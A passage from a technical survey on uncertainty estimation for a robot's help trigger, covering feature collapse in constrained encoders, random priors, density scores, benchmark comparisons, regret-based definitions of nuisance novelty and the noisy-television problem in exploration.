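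where $q(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the data. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. For inputs with high density, the entropy of the classifier's probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty. DUQ mixes the two, because an ambiguous input lies between two centroids and therefore looks far from both. Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that one mixture model generally can't be the best classifier and the best density at once, which is why DDU keeps them separate.

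A robot policy has no classes, so a designer could either fit one Gaussian to all the features or treat groups of similar movements as classes. With the second option, the density would depend on how the movements were grouped.

### A random prior on a constrained encoder

With a constrained encoder, $\phi(x^*)$ no longer equals $\phi(x_i)$, so the proof of inherited collapse no longer applies, but the ensemble members may still agree at $x^*$. The bound proved for nearby features is an upper limit on how much the spread can rise with the feature distance $\delta$, and there is no corresponding lower bound. If every prior is linear in the features and the demonstrations vary in every feature direction, each trainable part can learn to cancel its prior everywhere, and the spread stays small at any distance. RND has the same weakness if its predictor can match the target away from the demonstrations.

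The prior must therefore vary in a way that the trainable part can't continue beyond the data, as the random cosine waves of Diaz-Bone and colleagues do. With many waves of length scale $\ell$, unit prior variance and a single noise-free training input, the exact posterior variance at feature distance $\delta$ is

$$u=1-\exp(-\delta^2/\ell^2),$$

which grows steadily from 0 to 1.

The table applies this formula to the robot with $\ell=100$. The lighting change shifts all 100,000 pixels by a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the earlier example. One encoder preserves every pixel distance exactly, while the other shrinks differences in lighting and tablecloth twentyfold but keeps differences in the tea unchanged.

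| Scene | Pixel distance | Score, all distances preserved | Score, lighting and cloth shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug of tea | 28 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary mug, slightly different light | 32 | 0.095 | 0.00025 |
| Red tablecloth | 490 | 1.00 | 0.058 |

An encoder that preserves distances perfectly has the same problem as a prior on raw pixels, because any threshold that catches the tea also stops the robot when the light changes. The second encoder ranks the scenes correctly, and a threshold of 0.07 would separate them, though only narrowly.

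Residual connections make the second encoder more plausible than it may look. If the demonstrations varied the lighting and tablecloth, training encourages the encoder to shrink those differences, but it doesn't particularly encourage shrinking the difference that tea makes. An unconstrained network without residual connections can lose a difference that no layer has learned to pass on, whereas a residual network passes it through unchanged unless some $g$ cancels it. The cap limits how much each $g$ can cancel.

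Liu and colleagues go further and expect the bi-Lipschitz condition to preserve meaningful distances rather than pixel distances. The condition alone can't do that, because spectral normalisation treats every direction in the image alike. The training data can't determine which differences matter either, as the earlier example with two coordinates showed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest in their DUQ paper that the network be designed to ignore differences known to be irrelevant, as convolutions do with an object's position in a picture.

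SNGP is the closest of these designs to a random prior on a constrained encoder. Its random layer is frozen, and in regression, an ensemble whose priors and trainable parts are both linear in $\Phi(x)$ would sample from exactly the posterior whose variance SNGP computes. A brief literature search found no published experiment that puts a neural random prior ensemble or RND on top of a constrained encoder, but the search was too narrow to rule one out.

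Such an experiment would be worth running because an ensemble can represent epistemic uncertainty with several distinct modes, which the other output stages can't. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out this limitation of these single-network methods. If half of an ensemble's members tipped the mug and the other half kept it level, an operator could see both proposals, whereas a variance or a density would give only one number.

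### Routes that relax or avoid the constraint

Spectral normalisation has to be in place while the encoder trains, which is no help to somebody who has downloaded a finished policy with billions of weights. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the network as it is and look for an earlier layer that hasn't collapsed yet. For each layer they compute two numbers. One is the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes,

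$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance around the class means and $\Sigma_T$ the covariance around the overall mean. A value near zero means that each class has shrunk to a point. The other is the accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean. They choose the most accurate layer whose variance share is above 0.2, compress its output and fit a density to it, as DDU does.

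In a 50-layer image network, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some intermediate layers still passed both tests. The method also works on networks without residual connections, which the usual proof does not cover. Its weakness for a help trigger is that the variance share measures differences among training inputs. A layer that varies widely with lighting passes the test even if it retains no information about what is inside a mug. The test also needs class labels, though an earlier method by the same two researchers handles regression by combining models built on all the intermediate layers.

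Reconstruction offers another way to keep information. A second network, the decoder $\psi$, learns to recover the image from the features. If it recovers two images to within an error $\epsilon$ each, and its Lipschitz constant is $M$, then the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\ge\frac{\|x-x'\|-2\epsilon}{M}.$$

This is the kind of lower bound that residual blocks provide, but it holds only for images that the decoder recovers. A decoder trained on empty mugs may reconstruct a mug of tea as an empty mug, in which case the bound doesn't apply to the image with tea. A large reconstruction error could itself serve as a warning, but the error would probably be small because the tea covers only 200 of 100,000 pixels.

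Contrastive training moves the features of two altered copies of the same picture together and pushes the features of different pictures apart. Mukhoti and colleagues mention it as a possible source of well-spread features, but note that it relies on very large datasets and a lot of compute. The alterations determine what the encoder learns to ignore. Random recolouring would make the encoder less sensitive to the red of a tablecloth, and perhaps also to the brown of the tea.

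Discriminant distance-aware representation (DDAR), a 2024 method, relaxes the Lipschitz constraint and learns a set of prototypes in feature space. The network compares each input with these prototypes.

Other recent designs make the constraint more exact. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds a network whose overall lower and upper constants the designer sets in advance, and uses it in DUQ instead of the gradient penalty. This avoids multiplying loose bounds layer by layer, but the designer still has to choose the constants. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) uses no residual connections. It adds a bi-Lipschitz regularisation term to the loss and uses activation functions that are never completely flat. The common ReLU maps every negative number to zero, so it can merge inputs by itself, whereas a leaky ReLU only shrinks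 negative numbers.

A known upper constant is enough for a different kind of guarantee, one that needs no feature space. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that the true function $f$ and the learned function $\hat f$ share a known Lipschitz constant $L$. For any training input $x_i$,

$$|f(x^*)-\hat f(x^*)|\le|f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)|+2L\,\|x^*-x_i\| .$$

The bound grows with distance from the data, as a help trigger requires. It could be practical for an arm that acts on a handful of joint angles. With camera images, it again depends on pixel distance, and the assumption about $f$ is hard to defend because changing a few hundred pixels can change the correct movement from tipping the mug to keeping it level.

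## Testing a constrained encoder for remaining collapse

Residual blocks with normalised weights keep different inputs apart only if no layer's output has fewer dimensions than its input. Image encoders don't meet this requirement, because they shrink the image several times to produce a short feature vector. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved that no map from $n$ numbers to fewer than $n$ numbers can be bi-Lipschitz. Some collapse therefore remains after any amount of spectral normalisation, and a designer has to test whether it affects inputs that matter.

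### Why a shorter feature vector forces collapse

Together, the two bounds would make the encoder a continuous map that gives every input a different output. A theorem L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911 implies that no such map exists from an open region of $n$-dimensional space into a space of lower dimension.

The case of two inputs and one feature shows why. Around any circle in the input plane, the feature's value rises from its lowest to its highest along one arc and falls back along the other, so it takes every value in between at least twice. The circle can be as small as we like, so there are collapsed pairs arbitrarily close to every input.

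The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value, shows where a larger encoder collapses. With 100,000 pixel values and 300 features, its rank is at most 300, so its null space has at least 99,700 independent directions. Moving the image along them doesn't change the features to first order. A step of length $\epsilon$ in the null space changes the features by only about $\epsilon^2$, times a factor for the encoder's curvature. After $N$ steps that don't cancel out, the image has moved by about $N\epsilon$ and the features by at most about $N\epsilon^2$. Moving the image by 10 therefore changes the features by roughly 1 if it takes a hundred steps of 0.1, and by roughly 0.01 if it takes ten thousand steps of 0.001.

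The theorem covers every possible image, including static. A camera above one table records a far smaller set. If its pictures varied in only 50 independent ways, such as the position of each object and the angle of the light, 300 features could in principle distinguish them all. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that different images get different features, but it doesn't show that an encoder gives a full mug and an empty one the same features.

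### What survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues also looked for a weaker guarantee that might explain why constrained encoders had worked well in practice. Convolutional networks usually shrink an image with strided convolutions. A convolution with stride 2 gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by deleting every second row and column, and the deletion merges different inputs. For example, deleting every second pixel turns both 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1. Blurring the image first keeps fine stripes from looking like a plain surface after the deletion, but it averages the stripes out to nearly zero, so the encoder still loses them.

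Broad patterns survive. If an encoder keeps one pixel in $D$ along each side, its final grid can represent any pattern that repeats no faster than once every $2D$ pixels. Let $H$ be a filter that keeps only these low frequencies, and let $h(x)=x+g(x)$ be a residual block whose branch $g$ has Lipschitz constant below 1. Smith and colleagues show that, under a condition on the two images,

$$\|H(h(x))-H(h(x'))\|\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\|H(x)-H(x')\|$$

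for some $\alpha<1$. The argument is the earlier one for residual blocks, applied to filtered images. It needs $g$ to shrink low-frequency differences. Normalised convolutions do this, because a convolution scales each frequency separately. A ReLU is harder to control because it mixes frequencies. It multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which smears the image's spectrum. Smearing can't increase the content of a frequency band that already holds more than any other band of the same width. The condition is therefore that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images in this sense, and that they still dominate it at every ReLU inside the network.

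The second half of the condition often failed in their experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with a cap of 0.9 on the Lipschitz constant, low frequencies dominated 86% of the inputs but only 18% of the outputs of the first block. The conclusion still held, as the branch shrank the low-frequency difference for every pair they tested with caps below 1, on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also did so with caps of 3, 6 and 9 and with no cap at all, so the constraint can't explain the result there. On handwritten digits, the conclusion failed for about 40% of the data in the first block of the network without a cap. The check is also weak, since a block passes even if it preserves only a thousandth of the low-frequency difference.

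The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will register fine detail. A hairline crack in a mug's handle, the print on a warning label or a thin cable across the rack may make an image differ from the demonstrations mainly at high frequencies. The network might still register the difference, because its early layers can turn a fine texture into a broad signal in another channel before the network shrinks the image.

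Small objects are also at risk of collapse. Suppose the tea's 200 pixel values form a uniform square about 8 pixels wide in three colour channels, and the encoder shrinks the image by a factor of 32. An ideal filter at that resolution keeps only 6% of the tea's squared difference. If the red tablecloth's 60,000 values form one large square, the filter keeps about 90% of the tablecloth's squared difference. The tea's pixel distance of 28 becomes a protected distance of about 7, while the tablecloth's falls from 490 to about 466. The tablecloth now outweighs the tea by a factor of 67, up from 17.

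### Searching for distant images with nearly equal features

The null-space argument doubles as a recipe for finding collapsed pairs. Start from an image, step in the null space, recompute the Jacobian and repeat. Smith and colleagues give this version only for completeness, because it requires the Jacobian's singular vectors at every step, which is too expensive for large networks. The search they ran needs one gradient per step:

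1. Choose an image $x_0$, store its features $y_0=\phi(x_0)$, and set $x$ to a slightly altered copy of $x_0$.
2. Draw a random direction $v$ in image space.
3. Compute the gradient $r$ of the feature distance $\|\phi(x)-y_0\|$ with respect to the image.
4. Remove the part of $v$ that points along the gradient: $u=v-\frac{v\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r$.
5. Move $x$ a short distance along $u$ and return to step 2.

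Each step at right angles to the gradient moves the image further from $x_0$ but leaves the feature distance almost unchanged. The small errors add up, so the features drift a little.

On CIFAR-10, the search moved images by a distance of about 4.47. The features moved by 0.89 in a network with a cap of 0.9 and by 0.67 in a network without a cap, so the cap made collapse harder to find but did not eliminate it. Low-frequency changes were the easiest to make without moving the features much, with feature movements of 0.63 and 0.48, although the theory suggests they should be the hardest. When Smith and colleagues inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block, which enforces the theorem's condition, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that barely moved the features. The filters also made the network much less accurate.

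A successful search proves that the encoder has merged two distant images, but those images are photographs with accumulated random changes, which a camera may never record. If the search fails, collapsed pairs may still exist, because the search follows random paths for a finite number of steps. The feature distances should be divided by the typical feature distance between two ordinary photographs. Otherwise, doubling all of an encoder's features would double the result without separating any images better. For the table-clearing robot, a designer could restrict the random steps to the pixels inside the mug to test whether the encoder responds to that region at all.

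### Comparing the densities of familiar and novel features

Mukhoti and colleagues used real novel data. In outline:

1. Fit a density to the features of the training data, such as DDU's one Gaussian per class.
2. Compute the log-density of the features of familiar inputs that the encoder has not trained on.
3. Do the same for inputs from another source.
4. Draw both sets of values as histograms and look for overlap.

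The networks were trained on handwritten digits, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and tested with pictures of clothes as the novel data. With an 18-layer residual network and spectral normalisation, the histograms for digits and clothes didn't overlap. They overlapped with LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures that have neither shortcuts nor a constraint. Because the architecture and the constraint changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

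Histograms that don't overlap show that the encoder and the density can distinguish these digits from these clothes, but they give little information about tea. Histograms of thousands of pictures can also appear to have little overlap even when the one dangerous kind of scene falls within it, so a robot's designer should plot each kind of novel scene separately.

Overlap may also mean either that the encoder has merged the inputs or that the features differ in a way the density doesn't detect. To distinguish these explanations, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, train a linear classifier to separate familiar features from novel ones and test it on held-out examples. This "oracle" is trained on novel data, which a deployed detector doesn't have. If it succeeds where the density fails, the encoder has kept the information and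 the designer should change the score. If it also fails, the encoder is more likely the cause.

One of their examples is a clear case of collapse. They trained an 18-layer residual network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats' features. The Mahalanobis distance from the training features separated dogs from pictures of the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had shortcut connections, so an architecture that avoids collapse for digits and clothes doesn't avoid it for every kind of new input.

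### Testing pairs that differ in one object

A more direct test for the robot uses pairs of photographs. Fix the camera, photograph the table with an empty mug, pour in the tea without moving anything, and photograph it again. For the two images $x$ and $x'$, compute

$$R=\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

This follows from the definition of a bi-Lipschitz map, and it is similar to Smith and colleagues' comparison of distances before and after each block. The lower constant $L_1$ can be no larger than the $R$ of any measured pair. However, no number of measured pairs can prove that $L_1$ is larger than zero, because the next pair might collapse.

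The ratio can mislead on its own, because a small object has a small pixel distance in the denominator. Suppose the measurements come out as follows:

| Change between the photographs | Pixel distance | Feature distance | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only camera noise | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Tea in the mug | 28 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| Red tablecloth | 490 | 4.9 | 0.01 |

Measured by the ratio, the encoder preserves the tea two and a half times as well as the tablecloth. But the tea moves the features only 1.4 times as far as camera noise does, and the tablecloth moves them seven times as far as the tea. A score that grows with feature distance would barely rise for the tea. Comparing feature distances with those between repeated photographs of an unchanged scene is therefore as important as the ratio, and it also removes the arbitrary scale of the features.

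Even a large feature distance within the pair isn't enough, because the tea may have moved the features onto another demonstration. A mug with a dark glaze inside might have the same features as a mug of tea, for example. The designer should also compute the distance from $\phi(x')$ to the nearest training features,

$$\min_i\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_i)\|,$$

and repeat the test with several mugs, positions and fill levels. If every pair passes, the encoder registers tea under those conditions. It may still miss a cracked handle or a sleeping cat in the rack, so each object that could change the right movement needs its own pairs. The random prior needs a check as well, since ensemble members can agree about features that lie far apart.

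### Image benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

The early evidence for constrained encoders came mostly from telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers. van Amersfoort and colleagues reported the largest improvement. The table sets the constrained versions of their two deep kernel methods beside the unconstrained scores already given:

| Method | Encoder | Spectral normalisation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
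| SV-DKL | VGG-19, no shortcuts | No | 0.498 |
| SV-DKL | Wide residual network | Yes | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19, no shortcuts | No | 0.876 |
| GPDNN with the constraint, which is DUE | Wide residual network | Yes | 0.958 |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide residual network | No | 0.932 |

The rise from 0.498 to 0.959 cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because the encoder changed as well. The table has no row for a deep kernel method on a wide residual network without normalisation, which would have separated the two effects. The ordinary classifier's result suggests that the architecture accounts for a good part of the gain.

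Smith and colleagues varied the constraint within one architecture and found no benefit. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.935 with a cap of 0.9, 0.941 with a cap of 3 and 0.956 with no cap. These differences are within the variation between training runs. For CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.869, 0.897 and 0.902. The strictest cap therefore did slightly worse than no cap, and it also lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 94.5%.

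DDU's results were better. Mukhoti and colleagues reported scores of 0.979 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 and 0.913 for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The entropy of an ordinary classifier scored 0.944 and 0.894 on the same tests, and an ensemble of five scored 0.977 and 0.921. DDU changes both the encoder and the score, so part of the gain may come from measuring density instead of entropy. Scores were much lower on harder pictures. For networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult collection of objects from other categories, DDU scored 0.594 with a 50-layer residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. An ensemble of three, scored by the disagreement between its members, reached 0.555 and 0.580.

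#### Shortcuts compared with normalisation

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared three versions of the same encoder: one without shortcuts, one with shortcuts, and one with shortcuts and spectral normalisation. The paper used two output stages, DUE's Gaussian process and NatPN, which fits a flexible density to the features.

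In a toy problem, two classes differed only in horizontal position, so a classifier could ignore vertical position. The encoder without shortcuts collapsed the vertical direction. Shortcuts alone prevented this, and the normalised encoder with a loose cap behaved just like the encoder with only shortcuts. Training a decoder to reconstruct the input did not prevent the collapse.

On real images, normalisation improved the detection of novel data for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not clearly for CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of medical images. It also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted data. For example, after training on grey digits, the constrained encoder did worse on coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint forces colour into the features, where it interferes with recognising the digit. If so, an encoder that must preserve the red tablecloth's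 colour may also lead the robot to choose a worse movement when the tablecloth appears. The caps in these experiments were 4 and 5, well above the value of 1 that the proof for residual blocks requires, so a tighter constraint might behave differently.

The choice of encoder and its pretraining had a clearer effect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, replacing an 18-layer residual network with a 50-layer one raised NatPN's average AUROC over five novel datasets from 0.818 to 0.891. Pretraining the 50-layer network on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised DUE's average from 0.817 to 0.902. These averages are inflated for every method because one of the five datasets consists of house numbers with wrongly scaled pixels, which almost any detector identifies as novel. But ImageNet pretraining lowered DUE's score for photographs of faces from 0.746 to 0.722.

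### Whether the uncertainty predicts errors

A help trigger has to detect inputs on which the robot would act wrongly, and recognising inputs from another dataset is only a proxy for that. In 2022, Postels and colleagues tested error detection directly. They trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and distorted the test images in 15 ways, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They then measured how well each uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from right ones, averaged over five training runs.

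They repeated the test on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. One dataset contained distorted photographs from Cityscapes. The other came from the driving simulator CARLA, where they lowered the sun from midday to below the horizon and increased the rain in steps. Besides SNGP and DDU, the table includes MIR and Monte Carlo dropout. MIR trains the encoder with a reconstruction penalty and scores inputs by feature density. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary. The figures are AUROCs for detecting errors.

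| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary classifier | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DDU came last or nearly last on every dataset, and on CARLA it was worse than guessing. SNGP was practically tied with the ordinary classifier's entropy on CARLA, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat it. They attribute SNGP's advantage over DDU to its uncertainty coming from the prediction itself, whereas a feature density does not depend on the prediction.

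DDU's poor result is consistent with its good benchmark result. Mukhoti and colleagues also used distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, but they measured how well the score separated distorted pictures from clean ones, and DDU beat the other single-network methods at that. A score can do this without indicating which pictures the network has misclassified. In the robot example, such a score would stop the arm because of the red tablecloth. RND shares this weakness with density scores such as DDU's. An ensemble with random priors may do better because it bases its score on predictions.

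Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each method's constraint, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. If the constraint were responsible for good uncertainty, strengthening it should improve error detection. The correlation between constraint strength and error detection was 0.76 for MIR, 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. They conclude that the strength of distance-based constraints doesn't correlate strongly with the quality of the uncertainty, and suspect that the cause is the use of straight-line distance between images. However, DUQ's correlation is strong and negative, meaning that a heavier gradient penalty went with worse uncertainty. The signs for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret, because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in both. The networks' first layer also reduced 784 pixels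 to 100 numbers, so none of the networks could have been bi-Lipschitz.

In one benchmark from this period that involved referring cases to an expert, Van Amersfoort and colleagues used DUE to predict how much a treatment would benefit each of about 750 infants, from a list of measurements. The error of its predictions was 0.91 when a random 10% of cases were referred, and 0.48 when the 10% with the highest uncertainty were referred instead. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76. In a harder version, with half of the cases referred, DUE's error fell from 1.63 to 1.05. These results are encouraging for a robot that acts on a few sensor readings, but less so for one that relies on a camera, because the inputs didn't need the downsampling that causes problems with images. The comparison also didn't include a version of DUE without the constraint.

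### Large pretrained encoders

Many designers now start from an encoder that others have trained on millions or billions of pictures. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested twelve encoders, from an 18-layer residual network to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. They took familiar pictures from ImageNet and novel ones from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

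Larger encoders kept more of the relevant information, but the improvement with size was slow. Even with the largest model's features, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect. Real detectors did worse than the oracle. With the alarm threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pictures, a detector using the highest class probability as its score missed 83% of the novel pictures with the smallest network and 56% with the largest.

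Part of the gap between the detectors and the oracle came from irrelevant features. In four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for a given novel dataset, and detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance without knowing what kind of novelty to expect. When they gradually replaced the measured covariance of the features with an identity matrix, detection of novel pictures improved even though the density described familiar ones less well.

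They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features formed a tight cluster with novel ones in a ring around it, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The 5% figure estimates how much these encoders have merged familiar and novel inputs, and a more flexible oracle might reduce it. The encoders were standard ones without spectral normalisation, so the experiment doesn't measure what a constraint would add.

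Li and colleagues raise another objection that is relevant to random priors. They trained a Bayesian last layer on the features of a pretrained network, using growing amounts of data. As the data grew, the layer's epistemic uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting novel pictures. They infer that epistemic uncertainty does not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. By the linear formula for random priors, this objection applies only along feature directions in which the training data vary. If tea moves the features in a direction that hardly changes across the demonstrations, a large dataset of empty mugs will barely reduce the ensemble's uncertainty about tea, but if ordinary scenes vary even slightly in that direction, enough data will eventually make the ensemble confident about it. A designer can check this before deployment by computing the difference $\phi(x')-\phi(x)$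 from a pair of photographs and comparing it with the spread of the training features in the same direction.

Pretraining data can also make a detector look better than it is. Some of the strongest models in a wider comparison of 54 had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, and this sharply raised their detection scores. That is a flaw in a benchmark, because the supposedly novel pictures weren't new to the encoder. The same familiarity would help the table-clearing robot, since the tea only has to be new to the policy. Fine-tuning on demonstrations with empty mugs could still merge full cups with empty ones, so the paired photographs should be run through the encoder after fine-tuning.

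## Separating irrelevant novelty from novelty that matters to the task

An encoder that passes these tests and registers the tea will usually register the red tablecloth too, so a random prior on its features can stop the robot for either. To discount the tablecloth but not the tea, a designer needs a criterion of relevance that doesn't depend on how much of the input has changed.

### Defining nuisance novelty by regret

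Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, use regret, the loss from the action an agent took minus the loss from the best action it could have taken. For a world state $w$, an action $a$ and the best action $a^*$,

$$R(w,a)=\ell(w,a)-\ell(w,a^*).$$

World regret depends on the true state of the world, including whatever no sensor records, so computing it requires access to the ground truth. Observation regret compares the agent with the best agent that has the same sensor readings. A state is novel if it differs from everything in past experience by more than a threshold. A *nuisance novelty* is one for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly.

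World regret and observation regret can disagree in either direction. If a lid hides the tea in a mug, the camera picture looks ordinary, and even the best policy given only that picture would tip the mug. World regret is then high and observation regret is low, and a help trigger would miss the novelty. This section is about the opposite case, where world regret is low but the system treats it as high.

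*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to software that names the activity in a video. It allows any two regret measures to disagree, including the software's own. In the paper's example, somebody knocks over the camera, which rotates the picture. The people in view are still doing familiar things, so world regret should be low, but the software keeps reporting unknown activities. A dancer wearing a new colour of shirt can cause the same error.

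In their experiments, they applied six kinds of visual change to videos and tested two leading recognition networks that had not seen such changes in training. Both became less accurate, especially when the colours were inverted or the video was rotated. Rotating a video doesn't change its correct label, but these networks often get it wrong, so asking a human would be reasonable. A novelty that leaves the right action unchanged therefore causes a false alarm only if the system would still have chosen that action. The red tablecloth is harmless only if the policy still reaches for the right place when the background turns red.

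*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which presents a test environment where an agent gathers materials on a grid, defines a nuisance more simply, as a novelty that affects neither the agent's task nor its representation of the world. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the height of a lamp is new but irrelevant. This definition is easier to apply, but it leaves out the difficult cases. A red tablecloth changes the robot's representation of the table, so it wouldn't count as a nuisance, even though it is the kind of novelty that sets off a false alarm.

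### How distance awareness can make false alarms worse

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and a brighter lamp raises every one of them by 0.1. The image moves by a Euclidean distance of

$$\sqrt{12{,}288\times 0.1^2}\approx 11.1 .$$

If a new object covers 6 by 6 pixels and changes each of their values by 0.8, the image moves by only

$$\sqrt{108\times 0.8^2}\approx 8.3 .$$

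An encoder that preserves these distances makes the lamp look more novel than the object. An encoder can reverse this order only if its ratio $L_2/L_1$ exceeds $11.1/8.3$, or about 1.33. The object would have to cover 8 by 8 pixels to match the lamp. A sharper camera doesn't help, because doubling the resolution doubles both distances.

A designer who expects lighting changes can subtract each image's average value before computing distances. This reduces the lamp's distance to zero and leaves the object's at about 8.3. But a shadow that darkens half the image by 0.2 still moves the image by 11.1 after the subtraction. The subtraction also hides thin smoke that brightens the whole image evenly, and the robot should probably report smoke.

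Boult and colleagues object to Euclidean distance for the related reason that it depends on the choice of units and ignores how much each variable affects the task. They propose starting the old and new worlds from the same observed state, taking the same action in both, and measuring the average squared difference between the next observations.

They tried this on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent planned its pushes with the wrong value for the pushing force. The measured difference between worlds grew with the error in this value, yet the agent balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of errors. When a constant sideways force acted on the cart instead, the difference also grew, but performance fell. Comparing consequences therefore removes the problem of units but doesn't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful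 one.

Regret does make the distinction, and it also suits a help trigger because it excludes failures that a helper with the same controls could not have prevented. If the sideways force exceeds the strongest push available, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The loss is high, but the regret is zero because the best action fails too.

### The noisy television

A score can measure epistemic uncertainty correctly and still be a poor reason to ask for help, as with the noisy television. RND's fixed target removes the error that comes from trying to predict random static, as Burda and colleagues intended. But each frame of static is still an image the predictor has never trained on, so its error in copying the target can stay high.

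That remaining error is epistemic because more examples would reduce it. If the target were a linear function of 200 pixel values, 200 linearly independent frames would determine it, and the error on every later frame could fall to zero. A nonlinear target can take far more frames, and learning to copy it on static doesn't help a robot learn about mugs.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, separated the two sources of error in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half showed a fresh random pattern at every visit. The agent explored for 35,000 steps while a second network, the world model, learned to predict the pattern in each cell. They ran RND on two different inputs:

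| Exploration method | Share of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half | Final prediction error there |
|---|---|---|
| RND on the pixel pattern | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| RND on the cell's row and column | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Random movement | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |

RND on pixels initially spent 22.3% of its time in the learnable half, then almost stopped going there. Its fixed target did not protect it from fresh noise. RND on coordinates avoided this problem because a cell's coordinates are the same at every visit, so its error fell as visits accumulated. The experiment is small and clean, with five runs per method, but it gave the coordinate version the right description of the state, which a robot with a camera would not have.

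Television static that makes an exploring agent linger would make an agent with a help trigger stop and ask for help. The system of Biré and colleagues returns control only after the RND error has dropped, so the expert might have to stay in charge for as long as the static continued.

#### Subtracting the error that will not go away

Curiosity-Critic rewards the agent with the world model's error before each update minus an estimate of the error that training can't remove. A third network, the critic, learns to make this estimate by predicting how much error remains after each update. In the noisy half, the error and the estimate soon cancelled out, and within 400 steps the estimate there was within 5% of the true noise level.

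Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward an agent for learning progress, which is the expected error of the previous model minus the error of the current one. They tested this in MountainCar, where a weak car has to gain speed in a valley. They added a control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers. They then divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each method reached.

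| Basis of the exploration reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement about the next observation | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features that reveal the agent's action | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Some of the decline occurs because the car doesn't move while it is frozen. With five runs per method, the RND figures are very uncertain, but the difference between the last two rows is too large for that to matter much.

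*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports a favourable result for another kind of feature, learned from the order in which states follow one another. Its agent reached every state of a 256 by 256 grid despite a region of noise. But the agent could still have spent long periods in front of the noise, and a trigger that fired throughout those periods would be a nuisance to operators.

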